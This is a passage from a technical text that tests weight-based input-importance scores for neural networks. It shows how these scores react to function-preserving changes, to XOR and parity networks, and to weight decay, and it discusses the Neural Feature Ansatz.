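We now test the scores from the previous section. Reordering the hidden units doesn't change the scores that add up contributions over them, so we leave reordering out of the table.

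| Score | Sign flip | Rescaling | Duplication | Cancelling pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute incoming weights | same | changes | changes | changes |
| Garson's score, weighted form | same | changes | same | changes |
| Garson's score, cancelling form | same | same | changes | changes |
| Path-strength score | same | same | same | changes |
| Connection-weight score | same | same | same | same |

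Most entries follow from the formulas. The two forms of Garson's score fail on different changes because they treat the outgoing weight differently. Rescaling a unit leaves each input's share of it the same but changes the outgoing weight, so it affects only the weighted form. Duplicating a unit splits its outgoing weight equally between two copies. The halves add up to the original weight, so the weighted form stays the same, but the cancelling form counts the unit twice.

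The scores can change without changing the order of the inputs. In Ibrahim's network, x₂ has the largest absolute weight into every unit, so it stays first on each of the first four scores however the units are flipped, rescaled or duplicated. The order of x₁ and x₃ can change, because x₁ has a larger weight than x₃ into unit 4 but a smaller one into the other three units. Adding four cancelling pairs of units with the same incoming weights as unit 4 raises the sum of absolute incoming weights to 11.66 for x₁ and 11.63 for x₃, which reverses their order without changing the predictions.

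The running example, y = (x₁ XOR x₂) + 0.5·x₃, is less robust. Three ReLU units can compute it:

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + 0.5·ReLU(x₃)

If neither x₁ nor x₂ is 1, the first two terms are both 0. If exactly one of them is 1, the terms give 1 − 0 = 1. If both are 1, they give 2 − 2 = 0. The network also satisfies Ramakrishnan's three conditions, so reordering and rescaling are the only ways to vary its weights without adding a unit.

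The weighted form of Garson's score assigns x₁ and x₂ each half of the first unit, whose outgoing weight is 1, and half of the second, whose outgoing weight has absolute value 2, so each scores ½ + 1 = 1.5. The third unit is assigned entirely to x₃, which scores 0.5. Dividing by the total of 3.5 gives shares of 3/7, 3/7 and 1/7, which is the correct order. Rescaling the third unit by c = 0.1 changes its incoming weight to 0.1 and its outgoing weight to 5. The unit still contributes 0.5·x₃ to the output for positive x₃, since 5 × 0.1 = 0.5. But x₃ now scores 5, and the shares become 0.19, 0.19 and 0.63, which ranks the least important input first.

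The sum of absolute incoming weights responds to the same rescaling in the opposite direction: the score of x₃ falls from 1 to 0.1. To push x₃ to the top on that score, one has to enlarge the third unit's incoming weight instead. Each of the first four scores has at least one change that puts x₃ first:

| Score | x₁, x₂, x₃ before | Change to the network | x₁, x₂, x₃ after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute incoming weights | 2, 2, 1 | rescale x₃'s unit by 10 | 2, 2, 10 |
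| Garson's score, weighted form | 0.43, 0.43, 0.14 | rescale x₃'s unit by 0.1 | 0.19, 0.19, 0.63 |
| Garson's score, cancelling form | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | duplicate x₃'s unit | 0.25, 0.25, 0.50 |
| Path-strength score | 3, 3, 0.5 | add copies of x₃'s unit with outgoing weights 2 and −2 | 3, 3, 4.5 |
| Connection-weight score | −1, −1, 0.5 | any of these | −1, −1, 0.5 |

The cancelling form of Garson's score does badly even before the change. It ties all three inputs because each input's shares of the units add up to one whole unit. Here it measures how many units the network uses for an input, and a network may use several units for something trivial.

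Some architectures allow changes that the tables do not cover. Without an activation function, one can mix hidden units freely. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, study two-layer linear networks, where multiplying the incoming weights by any invertible matrix and the outgoing weights by its inverse leaves the output the same. They use this freedom to arrange the hidden units' responses to a set of items in the shape of an elephant, with no loss of accuracy. A small case shows what mixing can do to a ranking:

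x₁ = ½·(x₁ + 10x₂) + ½·(x₁ − 10x₂)

The right-hand side, read as a linear network with two hidden units, has a path-strength score of 1 for x₁ and 10 for x₂, even though x₂ has no effect. The connection-weight scores, 1 and 0, are correct. The same freedom exists in the attention layers of language models. Zhao and colleagues point out that attention multiplies two sets of weights (for "queries" and "keys") with no activation function between them.

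The connection-weight score also fails with batch normalisation, a common component that subtracts from each unit's total its mean over a batch of examples and divides the result by the total's standard deviation. Multiplying all the weights into a unit by 10 also multiplies the standard deviation by 10, so the output stays the same without any change to the outgoing weight, but the products of incoming and outgoing weights become ten times larger. Dividing each unit's incoming weights by the standard deviation that the network uses, before computing the score, removes this effect.

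### Why the connection-weight score survives

The survival of the connection-weight score is no accident of the four changes chosen. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the score depends on the function alone, so that no function-preserving change can alter it. To see why, recall that the slope of a ReLU network's output in xᵢ is the sum of vⱼ·wᵢⱼ over the active units only. Now move away from the origin in some direction d, to the point x = t·d, where t is a large number. Unit j receives the total

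t·(wⱼ·d) + bⱼ

where wⱼ·d stands for Σᵢ wᵢⱼ·dᵢ. Once t is large enough, the bias no longer matters, and the sign of wⱼ·d decides whether the unit is active. At the opposite point, −t·d, the sign is reversed. Each unit is therefore active at exactly one of the two points. (We need a direction for which no wⱼ·d is zero, and almost any direction will do. Units with no incoming weights at all add nothing to the slope or to the score.) Adding the two slopes counts every unit once:

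slope in xᵢ at t·d + slope in xᵢ at −t·d = Σⱼ vⱼ·wᵢⱼ = Cᵢ

The left-hand side depends only on the function the network computes. Two networks that compute the same function have the same slopes everywhere, including far from the origin, so they have the same connection-weight scores.

In the running example, all three units are active far out in the direction d = (1, 1, 1), and the slopes in x₁, x₂ and x₃ are 1 − 2 = −1, −1 and 0.5. Far out in the opposite direction, all three units are off and the slopes are 0. Adding the two slopes for each input gives −1, −1 and 0.5, which are the connection-weight scores.

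A tanh network needs a different argument, because tanh levels off and the slopes far from the origin all go to zero. The sum Σⱼ vⱼ·wᵢⱼ doesn't change when we flip the signs of a hidden unit's incoming and outgoing weights, reorder units, merge duplicates or remove idle units. By Sussmann's theorem, such steps can turn any tanh network with one hidden layer into any other that computes the same function, so both networks have the same sum for each input.

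The guarantee for one hidden layer does not extend to ReLU networks with more hidden layers, where the score adds up the products of all the weights along each path. For example, in a network whose first layer computes h = ReLU(x) and whose output is y = ReLU(h), the score of x is 1. Adding a second-layer unit that contributes 5·ReLU(−h) changes the score to 1 − 5 = −4. The function stays the same for every x, because h is never negative and the new unit is therefore always off. Rescaling does not change the score at any depth, because Stock and Gribonval prove that the product along each path stays the same.

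Even with one hidden layer, the derivation gives cause for concern because it shows that the score depends on the network's behavior at inputs that cannot occur. The inputs in the running example are always 0 or 1, but the score of −1 for x₁ comes from points such as x₁ = x₂ = 100, where the network's XOR part outputs 200 − 2·199 = −198. On the actual data, raising x₁ changes the output by +1 as often as by −1.

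If only non-negative inputs can occur, some changes that make no difference to any possible output do alter the score. Gegenfurtner and colleagues show that one can then turn a ReLU unit around if units that are never off make up the difference. In the running example, the unit ReLU(x₁ + x₂) is never off, which makes this possible:

y = 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2·ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) + 0.5·ReLU(x₃)

This network has the same output as the original for all non-negative real inputs, but the connection-weight score of x₁ is (−1)·1 + (−2)·(−1) = +1 instead of −1. A user who took the sign of the score as the direction of the effect would reverse their conclusion.

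The ranking can change as well. The unit ReLU(−x₃) outputs 0 whenever x₃ is 0 or more, so adding it with any outgoing weight u doesn't change the network's output on the data, but it changes the score of x₃ to 0.5 − u. If u = −0.5, the two units for x₃ together compute 0.5·x₃ for negative values too, as a linear model would. This is arguably the most natural way to extend the network beyond the data, and it gives x₃ a score of 1, tied with x₁ and x₂. If u = −1, the score is 1.5 and x₃ ranks first. If networks need to agree only on the eight rows of XOR data, their weights can vary even more.

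### Normalising each unit

Someone who wants to keep using a score that depends on scale can remove the ambiguity by agreeing on a scale for every unit. Cha, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Function-Preserving Audits of Visual Weight Readers*, do this for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. They calculate the length of each unit's list of incoming weights and bias,

rⱼ = √( Σᵢ wᵢⱼ² + bⱼ² )

then divide the incoming weights and bias by rⱼ and multiply the outgoing weight by rⱼ. This is itself a rescaling, so it preserves the function, and all rescaled versions of a network end up with the same weights. Sorting the units by their weights removes the ambiguity of order too.

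Their purpose was to audit "weight readers", programs that receive the weights of one network and infer what it computes. In one experiment, each of 480 small ReLU networks stored a picture of one of six shapes by mapping each position in the picture to a brightness. A simple reader that used summary statistics of the weights named the shape correctly for 96.7% of the 120 test pictures. Randomly reordering the units and rescaling each by a power of two between 1/16 and 16 left the pictures unchanged, but reduced accuracy to 24.2%, not far above the 17% expected from guessing. In total, 87 predictions went from right to wrong and none from wrong to right. A more elaborate reader that ignored the order of the units fell from 96.7% to 20.0%, so rescaling alone was enough to cause errors. With normalised weights, the statistics reader scored 97.5% both before and after the changes.

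Naming shapes is a different task from ranking inputs, but the experiment shows that a method can work well on networks that all come from one training procedure while relying on a scale that has nothing to do with the function. (Training with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, is another way to fix the scale.)

In the running example, normalising stops the reversal in the weighted form of Garson's score. The shares are 45%, 45% and 9% whichever rescaled version we start from. But the choice of rⱼ is a convention, and other conventions give other numbers. For example, we could make each unit's absolute incoming weights, excluding the bias, add up to 1. The sum of absolute incoming weights then becomes the cancelling form of Garson's score, and the weighted form of Garson's score becomes the path-strength score, expressed as shares. Normalising this way therefore amounts to switching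 to a different score from the table, with the weaknesses listed there.

Including the bias also makes the ranking depend on where zero lies on each input's scale. If we code x₃ as 10 or 11 instead of 0 or 1, its unit becomes ReLU(x₃ − 10). The length r₃ rises from 1 to about 10.05, and the normalised outgoing weight rises from 0.5 to 5.02. The weighted form of Garson's score now gives x₃ 51% and the other two inputs 25% each. This problem did not arise for Cha and colleagues, because the position coordinates in their pictures always ran from −1 to 1. For ranking inputs, it is safer to leave the bias out or to standardise the inputs before training.

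Normalising does nothing about duplicates or cancelling pairs, and Cha and colleagues note that it does not cover every way of computing the same function. One can go further and tidy up the network. Ramakrishnan supplies a short program that merges units with proportional incoming weights and biases and removes units that contribute nothing or only a constant. This would catch all the duplicates and cancelling pairs used above. It would miss the following group:

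ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(1 − x) = x − (x − 1) = 1

No two of these four units are copies of each other. Together they add only a constant to the output, but they add 4 to the path-strength score of x. The program would also miss near-copies, like the pair with outgoing weights of 100 and −100, and a trained network is more likely to contain near-copies than exact copies.

Invariance also does not guarantee that a method uses the weights well. In the shape experiment, a reader that received the complete list of normalised and sorted weights was exactly as invariant as the statistics reader, but it identified only 71.7% of the shapes. Cha and colleagues also tested a reader that received each network's output at 81 positions instead of its weights, and it identified every shape correctly. On networks that stored handwritten digits, its accuracy was 74.0%, compared with 33.5%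 for the normalised statistics reader and 69.0% for the best reader of normalised weights.

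## Running the exclusive-OR test

In networks with one hidden layer, the connection-weight score (the sum over hidden units of incoming times outgoing weight, signs kept) survives every function-preserving change. It can still rank inputs wrongly when they interact. Each of the following four ReLU networks computes x₁ XOR x₂:

- A: ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)
- B: ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
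- C: 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ + x₂) + 2·ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
- D: ReLU(2 − x₁ − x₂) − 2·ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂)

The table gives the value of each term for all four input pairs, followed by the connection-weight scores:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 0, x₂ = 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 1 − 1 + 0 = 0 | 2 − 2 = 0 |
| x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 − 2 + 2 = 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 − 0 + 0 = 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
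| x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1 | 2 − 2 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 1 − 1 + 0 = 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Score of x₁ | 1 − 2 = −1 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 2 = −1 | −1 + 2 = +1 |
| Score of x₂ | 1 − 2 = −1 | −1 + 1 = 0 | −1 + 2 = +1 | −1 + 2 = +1 |

Someone who reads the sign of the score as the direction of the effect would conclude from A that both inputs lower the output, from B that neither has any effect, from C that they work in opposite directions, and from D that both raise the output.

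Adding 0.5·ReLU(x₃) to any of the four networks makes it compute the running example, y = (x₁ XOR x₂) + 0.5·x₃, exactly in all eight cases. The score of x₃ is 0.5 in every network. Ranking the inputs by absolute score correctly puts x₃ last in A, C and D but wrongly puts it first in B. An analyst who trusted B's scores and dropped x₁ and x₂ would cause at least four times as much squared error as one who dropped x₃.

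### Different functions that fit the same data

A and B agree on the data, but they are different functions. At x₁ = x₂ = 0.5, A outputs 1 and B outputs 0. Many functions can therefore fit the same data, and this ambiguity is separate from the earlier one, where function-preserving changes gave many sets of weights for one function. Normalising the units cannot remove the new ambiguity, because it only picks one set of weights for each function. Theorems like Grillo and Montúfar's don't remove it either, because they assume that we know the output at every possible input, not just at the corners of a square.

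Each network's output forms a stripe joining two opposite corners of the square. In A the output is 1 all along the diagonal from (0, 1) to (1, 0), and in B it is 0 all along the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1). *Logical Activation Functions* (2021) shows such a stripe in a trained network with two ReLU units and notes that the solution fails outside the range of the training data.

x₃ belongs in last place in both networks, so the difference between their functions does not justify the different rankings. If the inputs can only be 0 or 1, A and B behave identically, because the points between the corners never occur. If intermediate values do occur, each network's output still rises or falls at a rate of 1 as x₁ or x₂ changes, except on the creases where the slope changes direction, while the rate for x₃ is 0.5.

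The difference between A and B inside the square is not even what makes their scores differ. Consider a fifth network:

E: 1 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂)

A, D and E have the same output at every point of the square, but A's scores are −1 and −1, D's are +1 and +1, and E's are 0 and 0. The outputs of B and C also match each other throughout the square, but their scores differ.

A decomposition that Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, use for ReLU networks explains where these scores come from. Every ReLU unit is half a straight line and half a V shape:

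ReLU(z) = ½z + ½|z|

The straight halves of all the units add up to a linear function, in which the coefficient of xᵢ is ½·Σⱼ vⱼwᵢⱼ, or half the connection-weight score. Theiss and colleagues prove that this linear part stays the same under all the function-preserving changes they study. The score owes its stability to this fact, but it leaves out the V-shaped halves, and XOR depends on them. Splitting up A in this way gives

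A = −½(x₁ + x₂) + 1 + ½|x₁ + x₂| − |x₁ + x₂ − 1|

When neither input is negative, ½|x₁ + x₂| equals ½(x₁ + x₂) and cancels the linear part, leaving 1 − |x₁ + x₂ − 1|, which is E. The scores of −1 therefore describe a linear term that has no effect anywhere in the square. B is |x₁ − x₂|, which has no linear part.

### Why no single sign is right

Raising x₁ from 0 to 1 changes the XOR by +1 when x₂ is 0 and by −1 when x₂ is 1. A positive or negative score for x₁ therefore has the wrong sign half the time, and the average of the two changes is zero.

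The weights themselves stay fixed, so it is worth following them through A to see how the direction can change. Both hidden units receive x₁ with a weight of 1. The table shows what each unit adds to the output when x₁ rises from 0 to 1:

| Unit | Outgoing weight | Change if x₂ = 0 | Change if x₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x₁ + x₂) | 1 | +1 | +1 |
| ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Total | | +1 | −1 |

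If x₂ = 0, changing x₁ from 0 to 1 raises the second unit's total from −1 to 0, so the unit stays off and the weight from x₁ into it has no effect. If x₂ = 1, the same change raises the total from 0 to 1, which switches the unit on and lowers the output by 2 through that unit. Song and Li warn that an outgoing weight gives no information about importance when the unit is inactive, as happens here when x₂ = 0. The connection-weight score counts both units in full, so for A it gives the effect of x₁ when x₂ = 1 and ignores the cases where x₂ = 0.

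For B, the score never matches the effect. B's first unit responds to x₁ only when x₂ = 0 and adds 1, while its second unit responds only when x₂ = 1 and subtracts 1. These changes never happen together, but the score is their sum, 0.

The input x₃ avoids all this because it has a hidden unit to itself. *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights* (2017) states that, in general, inputs can interact only if their paths meet at a common hidden unit, because the output adds the contributions of paths that stay separate. Meeting at a unit does not guarantee an interaction, however, and in an ordinary trained network nearly all inputs meet at every unit.

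A natural fix is to multiply each product by the share of cases in which its unit passes the change on, much like the average slopes Mak and Blanning proposed. In A, the first unit always passes the change on and the second does so half the time, so the score is 1 − ½·2 = 0. The same calculation gives 0 for B, C and D. The four networks now produce the same ranking, but it puts x₃ first because both XOR inputs score zero.

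This result is unavoidable for any signed score that depends only on how the network behaves on the data. Suppose we reverse the coding of both inputs, swapping 0 and 1. An input that raised the output now lowers it, so its signed score should change sign. (This reversal turns the formula of A into that of D, which is why their scores are opposite.) But XOR depends only on whether the inputs differ, which the reversal doesn't change, so the score must also stay the same. Only 0 equals its own negative, so the score must be 0. A nonzero signed score for an XOR input must therefore reflect something other than the network's behaviour on the data.

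Scoring each case separately does not make the weights reliable. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) suggests multiplying an input's connection-weight score by its value to score that input in an individual case. For A with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, this gives x₁ a score of −1, although the output is 1 only because x₁ is 1.

Methods that use the network's behaviour also have trouble with XOR. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, apply a gradient-based score to a network that represents XOR, with (0, 0) as the point of comparison. The inputs get the same scores at (1, 1) as at (0, 0). One score per input is therefore not enough to distinguish a case where nothing has changed from one where each input would have raised the output on its own but the two effects cancel.

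### Which solutions training finds

It would matter less that B and E score zero if training seldom produced them. Theiss and colleagues trained 1,000 networks with two ReLU hidden units on XOR, each from different random weights, with inputs coded as −1 and 1. Training succeeded in 296 of them. After removing differences in the order and scale of the hidden units, they sorted the successes into six types. If we recode the inputs as 0 and 1 and scale the outputs to match, these types are A to E and the mirror image of C, in which x₁ and x₂ trade places:

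| Type | Number of networks | Scores of x₁ and x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| E | 88 | 0, 0 |
| B | 83 | 0, 0 |
| A | 34 | −1, −1 |
| D | 34 | +1, +1 |
| C | 32 | −1, +1 |
| Mirror image of C | 25 | +1, −1 |

B and E are the two most common types and together make up 171 of the 296 networks, or 58%. If each network also had a separate unit for 0.5·x₃, the connection-weight score would rank x₃ first in most of the successful runs. The remaining runs split almost evenly among the four combinations of signs because the starting weights were as likely to be positive as negative. For every run that leads to A, there is an equally likely run, with both inputs reversed, that leads to D.

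Freedman (2019), in *Copula Representations and Error Surface Projections for the Exclusive Or Problem*, coded the inputs as 0 and 1 and repeated the training with several starting points and network sizes. Most of the ReLU networks that converged computed the same function as A within the square, and B's function was the next most common. At x₁ = 0.75 and x₂ = 0.5, one of these networks output 0.75 and another output 0.25. A tanh network trained on the same four examples output 0.99 because it had learned a function close to one that is 1 everywhere except at the corners (0, 0) and (1, 1).

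The weights Freedman prints for the second ReLU network give scores of about +1 and −1, so the network is the mirror image of C. The same paper's exact formula for this function is B, which has scores of 0 and 0. The trained weights and the formula therefore give different scores for what looks like one solution.

S-shaped units have the same problem. Bland tested about 400 million weight settings for networks with two logistic hidden units and a logistic output, and found that the settings that compute XOR form 16 separate regions. Flipping the signs of the two hidden units and swapping their order gives 8 equivalent versions of each solution, so the 16 regions amount to two kinds of solution. In the first kind, x₁ and x₂ have weights of the same sign into each hidden unit, as in A, and in the second they have opposite signs, as in B. For units with a sharp threshold, the volumes Bland calculates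 add up to twice as much weight space for the second kind as for the first.

Even within one region, the sign of the connection-weight score can change. One of the solutions that Bland lists has these weights (a unit's threshold is its bias with the sign reversed):

| | from x₁ | from x₂ | Threshold | to the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden unit 1 | 13 | 13 | 6 | 10 |
| Hidden unit 2 | −10 | −10 | −15 | 10 |

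The output unit has a threshold of 15. Both inputs initially score 130 − 100 = +30. The incoming weights of unit 1 then change gradually from 13 to 10 and its threshold from 6 to 5, while the incoming weights of unit 2 change from −10 to −13 and its threshold from −15 to −20. Halfway through, the incoming weights are 11.5 and −11.5, and both inputs score zero. At the end, both score 100 − 130 = −30. In the starting, halfway and final networks, every output is within 0.01 of the correct 0 or 1.

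*The Loss Surface of XOR Artificial Neural Networks* (Mehta, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) maps the points where training on XOR can settle in tanh networks with one to six hidden units. The number of these points grew rapidly with the number of hidden units, even though the count treats solutions with the same training loss, such as sign-flipped and reordered copies, as one. A stronger penalty on large weights reduced the number. Not all of the points are good solutions, even for a function this simple.

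Different solutions sometimes deserve different rankings. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) describes a task by Jarvis and colleagues in which the output depends on whether two inputs agree, and a third input carries the answer directly, as +Δ or −Δ. A network can therefore solve the task from the third input alone or from the interaction of the first two. If Δ is very small, the network learns the interaction faster and relies on it after training. If Δ is large enough, the network learns the direct route faster. The two resulting networks use different inputs, and a good ranking should show this. A and B, by contrast, both need x₁ and x₂, so the way they use their inputs does not justify the reversal of their rankings.

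### Parity: exclusive-OR with more inputs

The parity of k inputs is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. If the inputs are independent and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability, knowing any k − 1 of them does not help predict the output, because the last input is equally likely to make the count odd or even. With ten inputs, the best prediction from any nine is ½, with a mean squared error of ¼, the same as with no inputs. Adding the tenth reduces the error to zero. A search that tests inputs one at a time, or in groups that omit at least one of the ten, therefore finds no improvement in prediction.

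Raising x₁ from 0 to 1 changes the parity by

(1 − 2x₂)(1 − 2x₃) … (1 − 2xₖ)

Each factor is +1 or −1, so the change always has size 1 and its direction depends on all the other inputs. The average change is again zero. The argument from reversed coding also applies, because reversing any two inputs leaves the parity unchanged.

A network like A can compute parity with k hidden units. With t = x₁ + … + xₖ,

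parity = ReLU(t) − 2·ReLU(t − 1) + 2·ReLU(t − 2) − …

and so on up to t − k + 1, with alternating signs. The connection-weight score of every input is 1 − 2 + 2 − …, which equals −1 if k is even and +1 if k is odd. Adding one more input to the parity thus reverses the sign for all the others, although each input still raises the output in half the cases and lowers it in the other half.

### What the scores can still do

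The scores that take absolute values do better on this test because positive and negative products cannot cancel. On B, C and D, as on A in the previous section, the path-strength score, the sum of absolute incoming weights and the weighted form of Garson's score all put x₃ last, and the cancelling form ties all three inputs. But changes that preserve the network's function can still put x₃ first on each of these scores.

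The path-strength score can also fail on networks that nobody has tampered with. Suppose the last term is 2.5·ReLU(x₃), which makes x₃ the most important input by a wide margin. Its score of 2.5 ranks it first in B, where the other inputs score 2, but last in A, where they score 3. For parity of k inputs, the error grows with k, because each input's score is 2k − 1 while its effect always has size 1. With ten parity inputs and an added term 5·ReLU(x₁₁), each parity input scores 19 and x₁₁ scores 5, although flipping x₁₁ changes the output five times as much.

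The signed score is also useful for inputs whose effect never changes direction. ReLU, tanh and logistic units never lower their output when their total input rises. So in a network with one hidden layer, if all the products of incoming and outgoing weights for an input are positive, raising that input can never lower the network's output, whatever the other inputs are. If all the products are negative, raising it can never raise the output. All twelve products in Ibrahim's network are positive, so the positive signs of its scores are reliable. No network that computes XOR can pass this check, because raising an input has to raise the output in some cases and lower it in others.

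If an input has products of both signs, the direction of its effect may change, but it doesn't have to. The earlier example ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) has products of 1 and −1, but its output never falls as x rises.

For the size of the score to be right as well, the effects must also be additive. Take the network

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + 0.9·ReLU(x₃)

with inputs of 0 or 1. The first term is the function AND, which never falls when x₁ or x₂ rises, and the scores are 1, 1 and 0.9. But raising x₁ has an effect only if x₂ = 1, so its average effect is 0.5, against 0.9 for x₃. Leaving out x₁ costs a mean squared error of 0.125 and leaving out x₃ costs 0.2025. The signs are all correct, and the ranking still puts the most important input last. The score of x₃ is exact because x₃ has its own unit and is never negative, so its effect is the same in every case, as it would be in a linear model.

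## When training makes weight size informative

The changes that have upset the rankings so far are somewhat artificial. Hardly anybody rescales a network's units after training, and training does not choose at random among the sets of weights that compute the same function. If training reliably ends at one particular set, those weights may be more informative about the inputs than the existence of equivalent sets suggests. The best case for using weights to rank inputs relies on this possibility, which depends mostly on weight decay, the training penalty on the sum of squared weights.

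### How weight decay sets the scale of a unit

Take a ReLU unit with incoming weights w and outgoing weight v, and write ‖w‖ for the length of w, the square root of the sum of its squares. Rescaling the unit by c leaves the function alone, so the fit to the data stays the same, but the penalty on the unit becomes

c²·‖w‖² + v²/c²

The product of the two terms is v²·‖w‖² for every c, so their sum is smallest when they are equal. Both then equal |v|·‖w‖, at c² = |v|/‖w‖. At a minimum of the penalised loss, the incoming and outgoing weight vectors of every ReLU unit must therefore have the same length. Shenouda, Parhi and colleagues (2023), in *Variation Spaces for Multi-Output Neural Networks*, call this the Neural Balance Theorem and state it for networks of any architecture. The result also holds if the penalty excludes the biases, provided ‖w‖ excludes them too.

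In the running example, y = (x₁ XOR x₂) + 0.5·x₃, an incoming weight of 0.1 and an outgoing weight of 5 on x₃'s unit put x₃ first on the weighted form of Garson's score. The penalty on these two weights is 0.01 + 25 = 25.01, compared with 1.25 for the original weights, 1 and 0.5. Among pairs with the same product, the penalty is lowest, at 1, when both weights are about 0.71. Training with weight decay moves both versions towards that pair.

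Weight decay can be slow to equalize ‖w‖² and v². Because rescaling never changes the fit, the part of training that improves the fit changes both at the same rate. Nyström (2026) notes in *A Commutator Framework for Selective Spectral Alignment in Deep Neural Networks* that, without weight decay, the difference between them keeps its random starting value in a ReLU network without biases, provided that the training steps are very small. Weight decay of strength λ shrinks the difference in proportion to e^(−2λt), where t is the number of steps times the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.1 and λ = 0.0001, plain gradient descent needs about 35,000 steps to halve it. After a shorter run, a unit's scale still depends partly on its initial weights.

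Once all units are balanced, the total penalty is 2·Σⱼ |vⱼ|·‖wⱼ‖. A cancelling pair of units adds to this sum without improving the fit, so weight decay removes it. Weight decay does not remove duplicates, because two copies of a unit, each with half the outgoing weight, add the same amount to the sum as the original. Splitting a unit like this and rebalancing the copies multiplies its contribution to the sum of absolute incoming weights by √2, but does not change its contribution to the sum of squared incoming weights, Σⱼ wᵢⱼ². The sum of squares is therefore the more sensible score for a network trained with weight decay.

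Weight decay also makes zero weights informative. If the output does not depend on xᵢ, shrinking all the weights on xᵢ leaves the output unchanged, because it is equivalent to shrinking xᵢ. It also lowers the penalty, so training isn't finished until those weights are zero. Conversely, an input whose weights are all zero cannot affect the output. This argument doesn't require main effects, so it also applies to the inputs of an exclusive-OR.

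### The exclusive-OR networks with the smallest penalty

The previous section described five networks, A to E, that compute x₁ XOR x₂. Each has two hidden units whose incoming weights are all 1 or −1, so ‖w‖ is √2 for every hidden unit. Only the outgoing weights differ. If the penalty excludes biases, the sum Σⱼ |vⱼ|·‖wⱼ‖ is 3√2 ≈ 4.24 for A, C and D, and 2√2 ≈ 2.83 for B and E.

No network with one hidden layer of ReLU units can compute XOR with a smaller sum of |vⱼ|·‖wⱼ‖ than B and E. For XOR, the sum of the outputs at (0, 1) and (1, 0) minus the sum of those at (0, 0) and (1, 1) is 2. A single ReLU unit can contribute at most |v|·min(|w₁|, |w₂|) to this difference, which is at most |v|·‖w‖/√2. The sum of |vⱼ|·‖wⱼ‖ over all units must therefore be at least 2√2.

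This counts against the connection-weight score, because B and E are the networks in which it misses x₁ and x₂ altogether. The sum of squared incoming weights does better. It ranks the inputs correctly in a balanced version of B with a separate unit for 0.5·x₃, where it is 1.41 for both x₁ and x₂ and 0.5 for x₃.

The same score can still rank the inputs incorrectly. If the last term is changed to 1.2·x₃, flipping x₃ changes the output by 1.2 and flipping x₁ changes it by 1, so x₃ should rank first. But the scores for x₁, x₂ and x₃ are 1.41, 1.41 and 1.2. This happens because the XOR part needs two units, and the score counts both in full although each responds to x₁ only half the time.

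### The Neural Feature Ansatz

Balance relates a unit's incoming weights to its outgoing weights, while a bolder hypothesis relates the weights to the slopes of the output. Let W be the matrix of first-layer weights, with one row per hidden unit and one column per input. The diagonal of WᵀW holds the sum of squared weights for each input. The average gradient outer product, or AGOP, is a matrix of the same size as WᵀW. Its entry for inputs i and k is the slope in xᵢ times the slope in xₖ, averaged over the data, so its diagonal holds the mean squared slopes.

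Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, proposed that after training the two matrices are proportional. They called this the Deep Neural Feature Ansatz, an ansatz being an educated guess at the form of an answer. The usual statement today allows for a power s:

WᵀW ∝ (AGOP)ˢ

*Emergence in non-neural models* (2024), a study of how models learn modular arithmetic, uses s = ½, which makes the AGOP proportional to the square of WᵀW. The ansatz also covers deeper layers, with the slopes taken with respect to each layer's inputs (*Average gradient outer product as a mechanism for deep neural collapse*, 2024). Only the first layer matters for ranking the network's inputs.

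If the ansatz held with s = 1, ranking inputs by squared weight would give the same order as ranking them by mean squared slope. The ansatz would also explain how weight size can reveal an interaction. In network B, the slope in x₁ is +1 on one half of the square and −1 on the other. These slopes cancel to an average of 0, but their squares average to 1.

The running example shows how closely the two sides can agree without being proportional. We take the balanced version of B, with its separate unit for x₃, and spread x₁ and x₂ evenly over the square, because B's slopes are undefined at the corners (0, 0) and (1, 1):

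| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared slope (diagonal of the AGOP) | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Diagonal of (AGOP)^½ | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.5 |
| Sum of squared incoming weights | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0.5 |

Researchers usually test the ansatz by computing the cosine similarity of the two matrices, which is 1 if they are proportional and 0 if they are orthogonal. Here it is 0.99 for s = ½, although the ratio of x₁'s score to x₃'s, computed from the weights, is twice what the ansatz predicts. The similarity can therefore be high even when the scores of individual inputs have sizeable errors.

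Radhakrishnan and colleagues proved the ansatz in special cases where training adjusts one layer at a time, for example when that layer starts at zero. Most of the support is experimental. *FACT*, a 2026 conference paper by Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues, reports correlations between WᵀW and the square root of the AGOP for the first layer of ReLU networks with five hidden layers. They were 0.90 to 0.92 on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 0.72 to 0.79 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. These correlations compare whole matrices, which for MNIST's 784-pixel pictures have over 600,000 entries. Only the 784 entries on the diagonal are scores of single inputs, so the correlations are encouraging but don't measure how well the two rankings of pixels agree.

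### Linear networks, and a ReLU network that breaks the ansatz

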